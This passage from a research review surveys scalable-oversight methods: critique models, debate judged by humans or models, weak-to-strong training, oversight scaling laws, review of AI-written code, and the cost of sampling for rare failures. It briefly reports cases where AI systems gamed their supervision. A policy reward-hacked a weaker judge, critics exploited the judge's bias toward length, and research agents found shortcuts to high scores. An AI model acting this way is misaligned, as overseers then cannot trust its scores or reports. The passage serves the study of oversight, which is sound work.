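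Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generate 28 candidate critiques and keep the one with the highest value of r + λh, where r is a reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages and λ sets how much those passages count. If one critique has two quotes and a score of 1.0, and another has five quotes and a score of 0.7, the first wins when λ is 0 and the second wins when λ is 0.2. The researchers don't know which value of λ would produce the best training data.

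They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator read the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. This comparison doesn't show how much reading a critique helps, because CriticGPT had also selected the answers in the first group. But a developer looking for bad labels benefits from both the selection and the critiques, and would need about 4 second reviews per bad label instead of 17.

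The programs in this 2024 study were short, and the critic saw only one piece of code at a time. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but did not test this by training a policy on labels from assisted contractors. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases into the labels, which would reduce any benefit from catching more bugs.

### Debate before a human judge

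A single critique can mislead a reader who cannot check it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for different answers while a person decides which is right. Their proposal depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Debate worked better in studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage, judges who saw a debate no longer consistently did better than judges who answered directly. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from showing judges evidence they lacked rather than helping them reason about evidence they had.

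*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In some exchanges two sides debated, and in others a single adviser argued for one statement, which could be the false one. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

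| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a different question on the same topic afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate on the same question and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant. But the percentages imply that the basic debate group had only 92 people and the adviser group 80. The nine-point difference between their final scores is little more than one standard error, so the evidence for debate comes mostly from the change within the debate group.

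Debate raised average accuracy from below 50% to above 50%, although with 92 people the final figure could still be due to guessing. The increase matters for voting, which helps only if people are right more often than not.

Judging a debate takes little time. Each side wrote at most 300 words, so a judge can read the whole debate in about two and a half minutes, which costs $0.63 at $15 an hour. If the judges' errors were random, 43 such judgments would be worth one perfect label and would cost $27. But their errors probably follow common misconceptions, so the real cost is likely higher.

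Keeping only confident judgments can make the data more useful. Among participants in the basic debate and in the groups that went on to discuss their answers, accuracy after the debate was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for the 27.6% of judgments that people made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. By the noise formula, 100 unfiltered judgments are equivalent to 5.1 perfect labels, while the 27.6 most confident ones are equivalent to 6.9. The others are so close to guesses that including them with equal weight makes the dataset worse. Group discussion took another 3 to 10 minutes and did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

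*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, found that debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Carro's result follows a similar pattern, which makes it less likely to be a fluke.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate a judge needs to read. It defines debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the correct decision. Its proofs suggest that, in principle, a few human judgments are enough even for complex problems. In practice, Carro's participants were wrong 42% of the time even though they could read every word.

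### Debate before a model judge

Developers could avoid the human time by using a weaker model as the judge. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, but the results were less consistent.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
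| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Every large model in the table was still more accurate after the debate than the human participants. In the COVID-19 study, too, models given human profiles reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

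Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Debate added 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with input from only the model that wrote the solution, and added nothing for the other two pairs.

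In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a developer can use problems with known answers to measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provides most of the benefit and leaves less to read.

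Debate may be more valuable during training, when the policy has time to learn what its judge overlooks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which could solve only 67% of the problems. In the debate version, the policy also learned to critique solutions. If the judge accepted a solution in six of eight sampled verdicts, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25.

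Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Avoiding the decline probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

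The critics could write at most 150 words. In trials without this limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to fail this way by default. The judge was always a model, so the experiment also doesn't show how people would respond to critics trained to win.

### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

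A strong model may already be able to do a task better than its supervisor can judge it. In that case, the supervisor's labels only need to show the model what the task is. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, called weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, in three steps that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out:

1. The researchers train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
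2. They have the small model label new data, and train a large model on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a strong model that scores 75% after training on weak labels has a PGR of 0.75. A score of 60% gives 0, and a score of 55% gives −0.25.

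Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on judging which of two chat responses is better. Nine Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in programming, and their second-best made results worse in programming.

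The weak model in these tests had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also describe a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. In that trial, one of the agents' better methods raised the score by 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The methods tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents had worked on.

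The agents also had help that a developer would lack when training a model on work that nobody can check. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score computed from those labels. The experiment shows that good methods exist for this dataset, but finding them without correct labels is harder.

Other studies suggest that the approach works best when the supervisor is close in ability to the model it supervises. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. The approach can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used images distorted in 19 ways, such as by adding noise or blur. For 11 of the distortions, the strong model ended up less accurate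 than its weak supervisor, so its PGR was negative.

Weak-to-strong training requires the least from human supervisors of the methods in this section. They label the data as well as they can, without critiques or debates. But the method doesn't give them a reliable way to judge any particular output. To check the trained model, the developer still needs some cases where experts know the answer.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

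Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger model. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

Engels and colleagues had models play four games as overseer and as opponent. They rated each model separately in each role and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena. An overseer has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and a 9% chance if it is rated 400 points lower. The researchers expect a model's rating in a role to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise steadily with its general ability, and level off once it has mastered the game.

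They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so four stages that each have an 85% chance of success have only a 52% chance overall. The table shows the estimated chance of success with the best number of stages when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

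| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Identifying a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberately planted flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Containing a model in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate had the best result partly because better models were better judges but not more successful debaters. The comparison also favours debate because a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time. The games are simple and the overseers were models, so these percentages don't apply directly to people. However, all four rates fall further as the model under oversight gets stronger, and that trend is relevant to people because human ability stays roughly constant while models improve.

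### Reviewing the work of coding agents

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. An organisation with enough reviewers and tools may still have a gap if it decides that using them costs too much. Code review at one software company illustrates how this gap can grow.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code). By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The table converts the published shares into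 counts for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median size of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

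He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. This could mean much of the earlier human review was unnecessary or that the automated tools replaced it well. But these measures miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain, which may cause trouble only years later. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

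Agents that act on their own raise a similar problem, because people may have to approve actions before they happen. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a model scored 125 difficult actions and decided which to refer to a person. To avoid missing any dangerous action, it had to refer almost all the harmless ones as well. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, reviewing them all takes 33 hours. Adding reviewers could also lead to disagreement about what to block. Three simulated reviewers had a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.52, though real people might agree more or less often.

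Checking only part of an agent's work can still take a lot of time. Anthropic's nine agents did 800 hours of research in five days. If reviewing an hour of their work took six minutes, reviewing all of it would take 80 hours, about as much time as the two researchers had spent in total on the original methods. Anthropic disqualified some entries because the agents had found shortcuts to a high score, and it recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods.

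### Looking for rare failures

When people can't review everything, they can review a random sample. This works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. If a failure occurs in a share p of outputs and a reviewer notices it with probability d, the number of reviews n needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - pd)} \approx \frac{3}{pd}$$

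If a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a reviewer who never misses a failure needs to check about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 10 minutes each, those reviews take 5,000 hours and cost $250,000 at $50 an hour. Reviewers who miss 30% of failures need to check about 43,000 outputs for the same chance.

| Failure rate | Reviews, none missed | Cost | Reviews, 30% missed | Cost |
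|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $2,500 | 427 | $3,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $25,000 | 4,300 | $36,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $250,000 | 43,000 | $357,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $2.5 million | 428,000 | $3.6 million |

A miss rate of 30% may be optimistic, since the individual annotators who checked medical answers in Cecil and Freedman's study overlooked about 80% of faulty sections. At that rate, finding a 1-in-10,000 failure takes about 150,000 reviews and costs $1.25 million. False alarms add to the work. If reviewers wrongly flag 0.5% of good outputs, someone has to separate about 150 false alarms from three real failures in every 30,000 reviews.

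A model can reduce the cost by choosing which outputs people see. Suppose it flags 1% of outputs, including 80% of the failures. One in 125 flagged outputs is a failure, and a perfect reviewer needs only about 370 reviews, which cost $3,100. The model has to screen about 37,000 outputs to supply them, which adds $370 at a cent each.

The 20% of failures that the model misses make up about 1 in 50,000 of the outputs it didn't flag, so finding one by random review would take about 148,000 reviews and cost about $1.2 million. This cost rises as the model gets better at finding failures. A cheaper test is to plant known failures, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs, and count how many the model and the reviewers catch. Reviewing 100 planted failures costs about $830. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted failures resemble natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues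 acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite different from ChatGPT's own.

For more common failures, a developer usually wants to know the rate as well as see an example. People can label a random sample, or a model can judge many outputs while people label a smaller set to correct for its mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares the costs:

$$C_{\text{people}} = \frac{c_H\,\theta(1-\theta)}{\tau^2}, \qquad C_{\text{assisted}} = \frac{\left(\sqrt{c_H A} + \sqrt{c_L D}\right)^2}{\tau^2}$$

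Here θ is the failure rate, τ is the standard error the developer will accept, c_H is the cost of a human label, and c_L is the cost of a model's decision. A reflects uncertainty about the model's mistakes, which human labels reduce. D reflects variation between the model's decisions, which collecting more decisions reduces.

Estimating a 10% failure rate with a standard error of one percentage point costs $7,500 if people do all the reviews at $8.33 each. The assisted method costs about $2,800 if A is 0.03, D is 0.09 and each model decision costs a cent. The saving depends mostly on A. If the model's mistakes are so unpredictable that A exceeds θ(1 − θ), which is 0.09 here, using people alone is cheaper even if the model's decisions are free.
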